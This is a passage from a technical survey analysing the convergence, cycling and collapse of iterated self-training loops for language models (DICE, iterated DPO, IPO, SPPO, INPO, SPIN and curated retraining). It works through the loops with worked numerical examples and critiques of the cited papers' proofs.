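| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

In the earlier example with κ₀ = 26 and c = 0.02, the bracket falls only from 12.2 to 7.1.

Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible:

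$$T \gtrsim \frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}$$

Because cκ₀ is at most 1, the numerator is zero or negative, so the formula never requires any rounds. The contraction argument has the same flaw because its fixed point U is larger than 1 + 1/c. κ₀ therefore starts below U, and the upper bound rises towards U instead of falling.

The constant term also depends on the starting model. If the starting policy's most likely response to some prompt has probability 1%, then c is at most 0.01 and the constant term is at least 10. Leaving round 0 out of the definition of c would not fix the argument. The definition would then guarantee κ₁ ≤ 1/c, so the starting model's influence on the bound would disappear after one round by assumption.

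This criticism is based on a reading of the paper's definitions, not a published result, and there seems to be no published reply to the paper that addresses it. Fu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that iteration breaks the barrier set by κ₀.

### A different reward and a very large step

The reward that the appendix calls "LLM-as-a-Judge" is the log-probability of the response. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, whose prompted judge can give a high grade to a response that the model would rarely write. Fu and colleagues cite the early gains and later levelling off in that experiment as consistent with exponential decay, but many other processes would produce the same pattern.

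In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Young (2026) writes that no theoretical account explains why a model can learn values by training on its own preference judgements. The paper appeared after the theorem and proposes its own explanation, which starts from human values that the model absorbed in pretraining.

The condition on β also makes the analysed loop unlike ordinary training. With n = 10,000, β has to be around 0.01, and one exact update then raises the policy to the power 1 + 1/β = 101. If the policy starts with Sydney at 40%, Canberra at 35% and Melbourne at 25%, one round reduces Canberra's probability to about 1 in 700,000, so a second round would change almost nothing.

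If updates were exact, rounds after the first would matter only for near-ties. For example, if the most likely response is just 1% more likely than its only rival, its probability rises from about 50% to about 73% in the first round and to nearly 100% in the second. Apart from near-ties, later rounds can only make up for sampling error, by sharpening the policy on prompts where the first round left it undecided. They sharpen it towards whichever response is most likely at that stage, even if that response leads because of sampling error.

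The paper uses β inconsistently. In the objective and the power formula, β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a small β allows a large step. In one lemma, it is a learning-rate parameter, which would make a small β mean a small step. The second meaning cannot fit the theorem, because the exponent would be 1.01 and a round would raise Sydney's probability only from 40.0% to 40.1%, far too little to reach the confidence the theorem guarantees.

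### The linear-softmax version

The general theorem assumes a finite set of policies, but a neural network has continuous parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore prove a second version for *linear softmax* models:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\langle \varphi(x,y), \theta\rangle\big), \qquad \|\theta\|\le B$$

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and training changes only their weights θ. The proof covers the space of weights with a fine grid, applies the finite argument to the grid points and shows that nearby policies have similar losses. The result has the same bracket as before. The size of the policy set no longer appears, and the bound instead gains the factor

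$$\left(d\log\frac{nB}{d\rho}\right)^{3/2}$$

where ρ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. For d = 4,096, a common width for the hidden representations of 8-billion-parameter models, d^{3/2} is about 262,000. Dividing by √n brings this below 1 only when n exceeds 69 billion pairs per round, even without the logarithm.

Fu and colleagues reduce this factor by assuming that most of the variation in the features lies in a few directions. If the variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, log n replaces d, up to constants. The new factor is much smaller, but at n = 10,000, with B = 1 and ρ = 0.05, dividing it by √n still gives about 12, which is uninformative as an upper bound on a probability.

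Another difficulty is that the limit B has to grow exponentially with the number of rounds, T, because the proof requires every exact update to stay within the allowed class. In this model, raising a policy to a power multiplies θ by the same number, so with β = 0.01, three exact rounds multiply θ by 101³, or about a million. B appears only inside a logarithm, so its growth loosens the bound moderately, but the stated bound treats B as if it did not depend on T. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover full Transformers, whose features also change during training.

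### A sharper bound from the same proof

The one-round upper bound still holds despite these objections. One round produces a policy that is confident on most prompts, given enough samples, a large enough policy class and a clear margin. The claim about repeated rounds needs a different argument, most of which is in the appendix.

Let A be the one-round error before dividing by δ, so that at most a fraction A/δ of prompts fail. Before simplifying, Fu and colleagues derive

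$$\kappa_1 \le 1 + \frac{A}{c} + A\log\frac{(1-c)(1-A)}{Ac}$$

With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and A = 0.1, this gives κ₁ ≤ 11.7. The proof then replaces this inequality with a simpler one that gives only κ₁ ≤ 111, which is weaker than the assumption that κ₁ is at most 100. Keeping the original inequality would have preserved a real benefit from repetition. If we ignore the small penalty term, A is proportional to √κ, so it falls from 0.1 in the first round to 0.034 in the second and 0.022 in the third.

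But this works only if A starts well below 1, which means the first round must already have succeeded on most prompts. When A is 1 or more, the inequality gives no information. The sharper bound therefore describes how later rounds build on a mostly successful first round, provided c and γ hold throughout. It cannot support the claim that repetition makes a model succeed when one round would almost certainly fail.

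The one-round argument also shows which responses the policy ends up favouring. Whenever a round gives the previous mode more than half the probability, it remains the mode. The fraction of prompts on which the mode ever changes is therefore at most the sum of the rounds' failure rates. With enough data, this sum is small, and on most prompts the policy becomes confident in the response that the starting model already favoured, whether or not it is correct.

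*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of convergence. It adds a KL penalty to the objective of SAIL, an existing method, and shows that the new objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition within a bounded region of parameters. Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global optimum, so training cannot stall at a worse point. The guarantee concerns how well training optimises the objective. Whether the optimum is a good policy depends on the preferences the objective contains.

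## Loops ranked by an outside preference: convergence, cycles and collapse

If a fixed judge outside the loop ranks the responses, each round can add information the policy lacks, so training can correct the starting policy's mistakes. The loop's outcome depends on whether the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking.

### Iterated DPO under a true reward

The simplest judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward r. If each round uses the last policy as its reference, k exact rounds of DPO give

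$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of the best response therefore tends to 1 as long as it starts above zero. Responses that tie for best keep their starting proportions relative to each other.

An appendix to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different claim about the same loop. It states that every round brings the policy closer to a target policy π* proportional to exp(r), as measured by KL(π*‖π_k). Two responses with rewards log 2 and 0 are enough to test this. The target gives the first response probability 2/3. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the policy also gives it 2/3 after the first round, but 4/5 after the second. The second round therefore moves the policy away from the target, raising the KL divergence from 0 to 0.049.

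The proof fails because it assumes that π* has the highest expected reward of any policy. In the example, π* has an expected reward of 0.46, but the second-round policy has 0.55. If π* instead stands for the policy that always gives the best response, the rest of the proof holds and shows that the best response becomes more likely in every round.

The original target, π*, gives the first response two times out of three, which is how often the judge prefers it. The loop passes through this point and continues until the policy always gives the first response.

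### Which pairs to compare

An exact round assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the choice of pairs affects how quickly it gets there. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, bounded the largest error in any implicit reward gap during gradient descent on the DPO loss with a fixed reference. If training compares all pairs equally often, this error is at most 0.588^T after T steps. With the mixed sampler they propose, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002.

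The difference comes from the shape of the logistic function. The gradient on a pair depends on the gap between the judge's win probability and the one the policy implies. The logistic curve flattens as rewards move apart, so an error of a given size produces a weaker signal for a lopsided pair than for a close one. The mixed sampler draws lopsided pairs just enough more often to compensate. With a suitable learning rate, one step then reduces the error to a remainder proportional to its square. The sampler uses the implicit reward to estimate which pairs are lopsided, so it does not need the true reward.

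These rates assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. Shi and colleagues tried an approximate version on language models for three iterations. On test prompts from the Safe-RLHF dataset, it beat the reference model 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy sampling and 73.3% for sampling from the reference. On a second dataset, its lead over on-policy sampling was 0.9 points, within the variation between runs. The same reward model was used to label the training pairs and judge the wins, so the figures measure how well training optimized for that model.

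Under Bradley–Terry, training reaches the same optimum with any sampler that covers all the responses, and the choice of sampler affects only the speed. For other kinds of preference, the sampler also affects the result.

### Win rates instead of rewards

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, works with any table of preferences. Let P_ij be the probability that the judge prefers response i to response j, and let μ be the distribution from which training draws the responses it compares. IPO maximises the policy's chance of beating an opponent drawn from μ, minus the usual penalty:

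$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi,\, j\sim\mu}\big[P_{ij}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

With η = 1/β, the solution is

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}\,\exp\big(\eta\,(P\mu)_i\big), \qquad (P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

This is the familiar reweighting formula with the reward replaced by an average win rate. Even if one of two responses always wins, its log-probability rises by only η/2 relative to the other.

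A win rate also depends on the opponents. Suppose that 51% of people prefer A to B and 51% prefer A to C, but 95% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, which makes it a *Condorcet winner* in voting theory. If μ draws the three equally often, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 65%. IPO therefore favours B, because B does so well against C, the weakest of the three.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DICE, prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every table of preferences. But for any particular table with a Condorcet winner, some distribution puts the winner on top, and the distributions they construct favour the responses people prefer. A loop with on-policy sampling can come to favour those responses by itself. In the example, suppose each round samples from the current policy, uses it as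 the reference and has η = 1. B gains first, while C is still common. Once C is rare, A begins to catch up, but it takes nearly 80 rounds to overtake B.

### A loop with three controls

Chen and colleagues then analyse what happens when each round's policy helps to choose both the next reference and the next opponents. Their update is

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\;\exp(\eta P\mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\mu_0$$

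Here μ₀ is a fixed source of responses, λ is the share of on-policy sampling, and η is the update strength. The control α sets how closely the reference follows the policy, from a fixed reference at α = 0 to the last policy at α = 1.

When α is just below 1, the loop changes the policy much more than η alone suggests. Each round keeps a fraction α of the log-probability changes from earlier rounds and adds a new one. If the opponents stayed the same, the changes would add up to η(1 + α + α² + …) = η/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, the loop would end at the same policy as a single round with update strength 10η.

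The convergence theorem covers every table P. If

$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\Big\|P - \tfrac12\Big\|_2 < 1$$

then the loop has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from any starting policy. The expression P − ½ means that one subtracts ½ from every entry, and the norm is the largest factor by which the resulting table can stretch a vector. It is zero when the judge has no preferences. The proof shows that any two policies end each round closer together than they began it.

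### Preferences that go round in a circle

Rock–paper–scissors is the standard example of preferences without a ranking. Suppose that each option beats the next with probability ½ + a. Choosing all three equally often is a fixed point, since every option then wins half its comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that this fixed point is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

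In that case, a policy that starts near the fixed point but not on it keeps circling and never settles.

When a = 0.3, 80% of judges prefer rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. With a fixed reference (α = 0) and fully on-policy sampling (λ = 1), the norm is 0.52, and the convergence theorem guarantees convergence for η below 3.85. The fixed point becomes unstable for η above 5.77. Between these values, the loop returns to the fixed point if it starts nearby, but the theorem does not establish whether it does so from every starting point.

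With η = 3, a policy that starts at 40%, 30% and 30% is within one point of equal shares after three rounds. With η = 10, the same start leads to this:

| Round | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 86% |
| 6 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

In round 4 the policy mostly plays rock, so training in round 5 favors paper. The policy switches to paper, and training in round 6 then favors scissors. Anyone who stopped after round 5 would wrongly conclude that the judges prefer paper overall.

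When the last policy serves as the reference, α² is already 1, so any on-policy sampling makes the fixed point unstable, however small the step. Many practical loops use this setting.

### A slight preference becomes a certainty

Consistent rankings bring the opposite problem, entropy collapse. Chen and colleagues call a ranking *strongly transitive* if the preference between two responses is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and any response ranked in between. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. Chen and colleagues prove that, for strongly transitive tables with no tied responses, a loop with α = 1 ends with all its probability on the response the judge ranks highest, rather than the one the starting policy was most likely to produce.

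For a question with one right answer, that outcome is what one wants. But suppose that 51% of readers prefer one poem to another. With η = 1, the log-ratio of the two poems grows by 0.01 per round, and after 500 rounds the loop writes the slightly more popular poem 99% of the time. An anchor to a fixed reference prevents this, provided α is not too close to 1. With two responses and a judge who prefers the better one with probability p, the loop settles at

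$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},1}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

If the reference gives the poems equal probability and η = 1, the favourite gets 50.2% with α = 0 and 73% with α = 0.99.

The general theorem for α < 1 is less informative than this formula. It states that, after enough rounds,

$$\pi_{t,1} \ge 1 - \left(\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\right) - 1\right)^{-1}$$

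where δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest difference in win rate, against opponents from μ₀, between neighbours in the ranking. Chen and colleagues read the bound as showing that more on-policy sampling leads to more collapse. However, λ enters as λ(1 − λ), which is largest at one half. As sampling becomes fully on-policy, the bound loses all content. In the two-response formula, λ does not appear at all.

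The theorem is also wrong to allow any reference policy. Suppose the judge prefers the better of two responses 90% of the time, with η = 2, α = 0.9 and λ = ½. The theorem guarantees that the better response will end with a probability of at least 42%, but if the reference gives it only 0.01%, the exact formula gives 23%. This gap matters because tiny reference probabilities are normal for language models. Every round also mixes the reference back in with weight 1 − α, so for α < 1 its influence persists in full. This contradicts the paper's argument that a diverse reference cannot prevent concentration because its influence fades over the rounds.

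A separate theorem in the paper shows that, with more than two responses, a single round of on-policy sampling can still increase concentration. Suppose that A and B are good responses and C is a bad one. Judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, so under Bradley–Terry they prefer A to C 98% of the time. Comparisons with C barely distinguish A from B, because both nearly always win. If training samples all three equally, A's average win rate is 14 points higher than B's. When C makes up only 4% of the samples, the lead grows to 19 points. With η = 10 and a uniform reference, this changes the odds of A over B from about 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. So as a policy learns to avoid bad responses, its samples separate the good ones more sharply.

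### Tests on tables of four responses

To see whether these patterns appear in less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 model responses on several attributes. They took four responses to a prompt, picked an attribute at random for each pair, and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran the update on every table for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities.

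On the cyclic tables, the average swing grew as α or ηλ increased, although some tables did not oscillate at settings where others did. On the transitive tables, the final entropy fell almost to zero. The researchers did not train a language model. Each policy consists of four probabilities, and each round applies the exact formula. The cycles may also be partly due to the method, because scoring one pair on one attribute and the next pair on another can create a cycle that no individual rater would endorse. We therefore cannot use the 118 tables to estimate how often real raters' preferences cycle.

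### Playing for an equilibrium

One way to handle cycles is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, rather than a single best response. Such a policy always exists. It is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the judge prefers wins. In rock–paper–scissors it plays the three options equally often, and where there is a Condorcet winner it always gives that response.

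A training loop may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. SPPO, proposed in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, estimates how often each sampled response beats the current policy and raises or lowers its log-probability accordingly. Li and colleagues write out SPPO's objective, whose exact solution is the update above with α = 1 and λ = 1, up to a normalising constant. With these values, the update never converges on cyclic preferences.

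The standard guarantee for updates of this type applies to the average of all the policies, not the last one. The average can behave well even when the policies swing widely. In the table above, which uses a different setting, the eight policies average 37% rock, 33% scissors and 30% paper. But using the average requires keeping every policy and picking one at random for each answer. Li and colleagues, whose guarantee for a related type of loop has the same limitation, acknowledge that practitioners use the last policy.

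A second method, INPO, also penalises distance from a fixed reference. In Li and colleagues' account of its objective, the exact update corresponds to λ = 1 and α = 1 − τη, where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the fixed reference. Substituting this into the convergence condition of Chen and colleagues removes η, leaving

$$\tau > \tfrac12\,\Big\|P-\tfrac12\Big\|_2$$

For rock–paper–scissors with a = 0.3, the last policy is guaranteed to converge if τ is above 0.26 and τη is at most 1. A weaker penalty can still work with small steps. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium attracts nearby policies as long as η is below 5. The penalty also changes the end point, because the loop finds the equilibrium of a game in which both players are penalised for leaving the reference. The result therefore leans towards whatever the reference already favoured.

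### Training on the winners alone

Many systems never train on the losing responses. Image generators, for example, often show a user several pictures, and only the one the user picks enters a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. The model produces K samples, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model learns to imitate the picks.

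In the limit of large K, each round multiplies every probability by exp(r) and rescales. This is the baseline update with β = 1, so t rounds of picking and imitating give the same result as maximising reward with penalty strength 1/t, even though the procedure computes neither a penalty nor a loss on rejected samples.

A small K slows the loop because a response's probability can grow by at most a factor of K in one round. In the Australian example, where Canberra starts at 30% and has a reward of 1, one round raises it to 54% with a very large K but only to 40% with K = 2. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the expected value of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It therefore stops rising only when all the remaining responses are equally good.

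Adding original data to every round changes the end point. If half of each training set comes from the starting distribution and K is very large, Canberra settles at about 52% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that such a loop keeps the expected value of exp(r) above its starting value.

These results depend on users picking what is good. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a fraction of hostile users who follow a different reward. For very large K, the change in one round is the sum of a positive term from the honest users, proportional to the variance of exp(r), and a term from the hostile users, proportional to the covariance between the two exponentiated rewards. If that covariance is negative and the hostile group is large enough, quality falls.

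If 40% of users give the wrong cities a reward of 1 and Canberra a reward of 0, Canberra's share of the answers settles at about 72%, because each group becomes more influential as the answers it prefers become rarer. A noisy outside judge can therefore make a loop settle on a mixture of right and wrong answers. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough to protect against hostile picks.

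### Weighting and filtering by reward

When a program can score each response, the loop can give more weight to high-scoring ones. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this method with the reward itself as the weight. A round that fits the weighted data perfectly multiplies each response's probability by its reward and rescales. Adding a constant to every reward changes this update, though it would not if the weights were exp(r). If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, each round doubles the ratio of their probabilities, but if the rewards are 12 and 11, the ratio rises by only 9%.

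Their analysis allows for an imperfect fit, with the policy taking S gradient steps on samples from an old version of itself before it draws new ones. With one parameter per response, positive rewards, a unique best response and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the loop finds the best response for every S. The gap to the best possible reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps. Exact updates would shrink the gap exponentially, so assuming them makes the last part of training look much faster than it is.

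Old samples can even help, contrary to the common view that fresher samples are always better. Suppose there are three responses and the best one starts with probability x = 0.01. If the loop draws new samples after every step, it can get stuck near a worse response for on the order of 1/x² steps, or 10,000. With S on the order of 1/x, it needs on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps, or about 460, again ignoring constants. But the theorem assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the difficulty of drawing a rare response at all.

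Keeping only correct answers is an extreme form of weighting, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model learned the distribution of kept answers exactly, it would make no mistakes after one round. In practice, gains take several rounds, which *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* attributes to limited samples. From 1,000 attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time produces 100 training examples, while one that is right 50% of the time produces 500. A better model therefore gets more training data, which improves it further. The same analysis predicts that the gains will level off.

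A loop can also stall on hard problems, because almost none of the model's outputs pass the filter and little data is left to train on. The paper proves that moving from easy problems to hard ones gives a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture, under certain conditions on the starting model, the difficulty and the number of samples. According to the paper's lay summary, this curriculum works best when difficulty rises at a moderate pace.

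### A judge who changes with the policy

In every loop so far, the judge's preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them drift. Each item x has a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, and the users share a preference vector w. The reward is the inner product of w and φ(x), multiplied by a number τ that sets how sharply users choose. After each round of picking and retraining, the users' taste moves towards the average features of what the model now produces:

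$$w_{t+1} = (1-b)\,w_t + b\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t+1}}\big[\varphi(x)\big]$$

Here p is the model's distribution and b is the speed of the drift.

Suppose that the model says Sydney 80% of the time and Canberra 20%, each city has its own feature, and the users start with a preference of 0.4 for Sydney and 0.6 for Canberra. Let τ = 1 and b = ½, with users choosing among very many samples:

| Round | Model: Sydney | Users' preference for Sydney | For Canberra |
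|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The users improve the model for one round. By then, exposure to its answers has changed their minds, and they reinforce the error in the remaining rounds. If their preferences had stayed fixed, the model would have ended up giving the correct answer, Canberra.

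Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, the loop can end at any item, with the model producing only that item and the users' taste matching it. If an item starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' taste, and no other item has the same features, it takes over completely. If outside data is added and the share of model-generated data in each round is small enough, the system has only one end point and reaches it from any starting point.

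The theorem requires model-generated data to make up at most about 0.3% of the training set when τ = 1, and at most about one part in ten billion when τ = 5, the value in the main experiments. Those experiments used shares of 10% and more, so the theorem does not explain their stability.

The experiments trained an image generator on ten classes. When all the training data was model-generated and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images, the classes stayed close to equal under either initial preference. The drift speed was only 0.01, so the initial preference still had 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Users with fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same collapse.

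The drift model is the closest formal analogue of a policy that judges its own responses, because its standard of judgement changes with the policy. But its drift rule is an assumption about how people grow used to what they see. A language model that acts as its own judge uses the same weights for writing and judging, and a training step can change the two abilities differently. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose by three points over two self-ranked rounds. In the drift model, the judge can only move towards what the policy already writes, so without outside data it can never learn to reject the policy's most common mistake, although a language model that became better at checking answers could.

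## Self-play against human demonstrations

SPIN always labels the human demonstration as preferred over the policy's own response, so the loop needs no judge. These labels are crude, because the policy's response is sometimes better. But they come from outside the loop, so we can say where training should end without knowing the initial policy.

### The loss and its fixed point

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the method. (They are a different team from the two groups led by a Chen in earlier sections.) Let π_data be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Each round draws a demonstration y from π_data and a response y′ from the current policy π_t, and minimises

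$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The penalty strength β is called λ in the paper's theory. With the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the objective is the DPO loss with the previous policy as the reference.

Their main theorem states that the loop stops only when the policy equals π_data. It assumes that ℓ is convex and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that the network can reproduce π_data exactly.

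Suppose first that π_t equals π_data. Then y and y′ have the same distribution, so any two responses are equally likely to appear in either order. The loss on them is the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z), which is at least ℓ(0) when ℓ is convex. The current policy already achieves ℓ(0), so no other policy can have a lower loss.

The proof shows that if π_t differs from π_data, switching to π_data lowers the loss when β is small enough. If the policy class is unrestricted, β need not be small, because a small step towards π_data lowers the loss for any β.

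The theorem also doesn't rule out other minima. The linear loss ℓ(z) = 1 − z satisfies the assumptions, but once the policy matches the demonstrations, this loss equals 1 for every policy, so the next round could end at any policy. The logistic loss avoids this because its only minimum at that point is the current policy.

### The exact update

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also work out the result of one exact round. Take two responses a and b. The training data labels a as better than b when a is the demonstration and b is the policy's response, which happens in proportion to π_data(a)π_t(b). The opposite label appears in proportion to π_data(b)π_t(a). The log-odds that a wins are therefore

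$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a)}{\pi_t(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(b)}{\pi_t(b)}$$

So the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log(π_data/π_t) as the reward. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let g_t = log π_data − log π_t be the log-gap to the demonstrations. Then

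$$g_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\,g_t+c(x)$$

where c(x) is a normalising term, as in the DICE update. With β = 2, each round halves the log-gap, and with β = 1 a single round closes it. Suppose that demonstrators answer "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, and that the policy starts with Canberra at 40%. Canberra's probability then develops like this:

| Round | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.1 |
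|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 49% | 62% | 80% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 72% | 80% | 77% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 62% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

Between ½ and 1, the policy overshoots but still settles. At ½, it alternates forever between 40% and 96%, and below ½, each swing is larger than the last.

When β is above ½, the loop also corrects its own errors. If a noisy round pushes Canberra down to 20%, the next round's labels favour Canberra more strongly. DICE cannot recover this way because it repeats the ranking from its first DPO training.

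### The experiments used a β far below the limit

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. With β = 0.1, exact updates multiply the log-gap by −9, so the second round would leave Canberra with a probability of about one in 10⁶², but probabilities changed far less in the actual training.

The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dialogues, and reused 50,000 of those prompts. Over four rounds of self-play, the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and finally 63.16. More than three quarters of the gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a point.

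Training stopped long before the minimum, after two passes through the data at a low learning rate, so it did not swing. The minimum would be useless because, with one demonstration per prompt, as with one label per pair, the exact update puts all the probability on the winner for any β.

Chen and colleagues take the gain of only 0.19 in the last round as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to one-fifth of its value in the previous round and then raised β fifty-fold. Both changes make the policy move less, so they may partly explain the plateau.

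The theorem also cannot explain why SPIN beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because both have the same optimum, π_data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on the demonstrations for one more epoch, its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23. SPIN's advantage must come from how the two methods differ over a limited number of training steps. Supervised training only raises the probability of the demonstration, whereas SPIN also lowers the probability of the responses the policy currently generates. Fresh responses seem to matter as well, since longer training on the first round's responses never reached the second round's scores.

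In one of their examples, the model learns a disclaimer more reliably than the caution behind it. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns, and the demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no access to current data. After three rounds, the model opens with the same disclaimer but then cites growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% from a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The demonstration contains no such figures, and the model may well have invented them.

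### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

Li and colleagues connect SPIN to *adversarial imitation learning*, an older method from robotics. That method trains a reward learner to produce a score that separates expert behaviour from the policy's behaviour, then trains the policy to raise its own score. In SPIN, one model fills both roles, because the new policy's implicit reward serves as the score.

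In this framework, each choice of loss corresponds to a distance between the policy and the demonstrations. For the linear loss, it is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the logistic loss, Li and colleagues identify the KL divergence, because exact rounds with β ≥ 1 satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

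With β = 2 in the two-city example, the bound implies that the divergence at least halves. It falls from 0.335 to 0.075 in the first round. The proof does not cover β = 0.1.

They also bound the *duality gap*, which measures how far the two players are from equilibrium. After K rounds, it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K}$$

where R_max is the largest reward allowed, and D and B limit how far apart two policies or two reward functions can be. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. It applies to the linear loss, bounded rewards and the average of all the policies, while SPIN as practised uses the logistic loss, unbounded rewards and the last policy. The theorem also sets β in proportion to √K, so a longer run takes smaller steps.

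Because the bound grows with R_max, Li and colleagues propose a variant called SPIF that keeps rewards small. It uses a squared error to pull the implicit reward towards +½ for demonstrations and −½ for the policy's own responses, and penalises changes in log-probability. On Qwen3-4B, the average over four benchmarks after three rounds was 66.7 for SPIF, 64.8 for SPIN and 64.9 for plain supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's advantage over supervised fine-tuning did not appear with this model.

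For SPIF's settings, the exact-update theory predicts that each round near the fixed point would roughly halve the log-gap with the added penalty, but multiply it by about −249 without it. Yet removing the penalty lowered scores on the four benchmarks by only 0.04 to 1.87 points. As with SPIN, early stopping seems to hide an instability that would be disastrous with exact updates.

### Why later rounds can go wrong

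Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that SPIN deteriorated after its third round. They trained Mistral-7B for five rounds, without the supervised stage that Chen and colleagues' starting model had already had:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, average of ten tests | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE, average of ten tests | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
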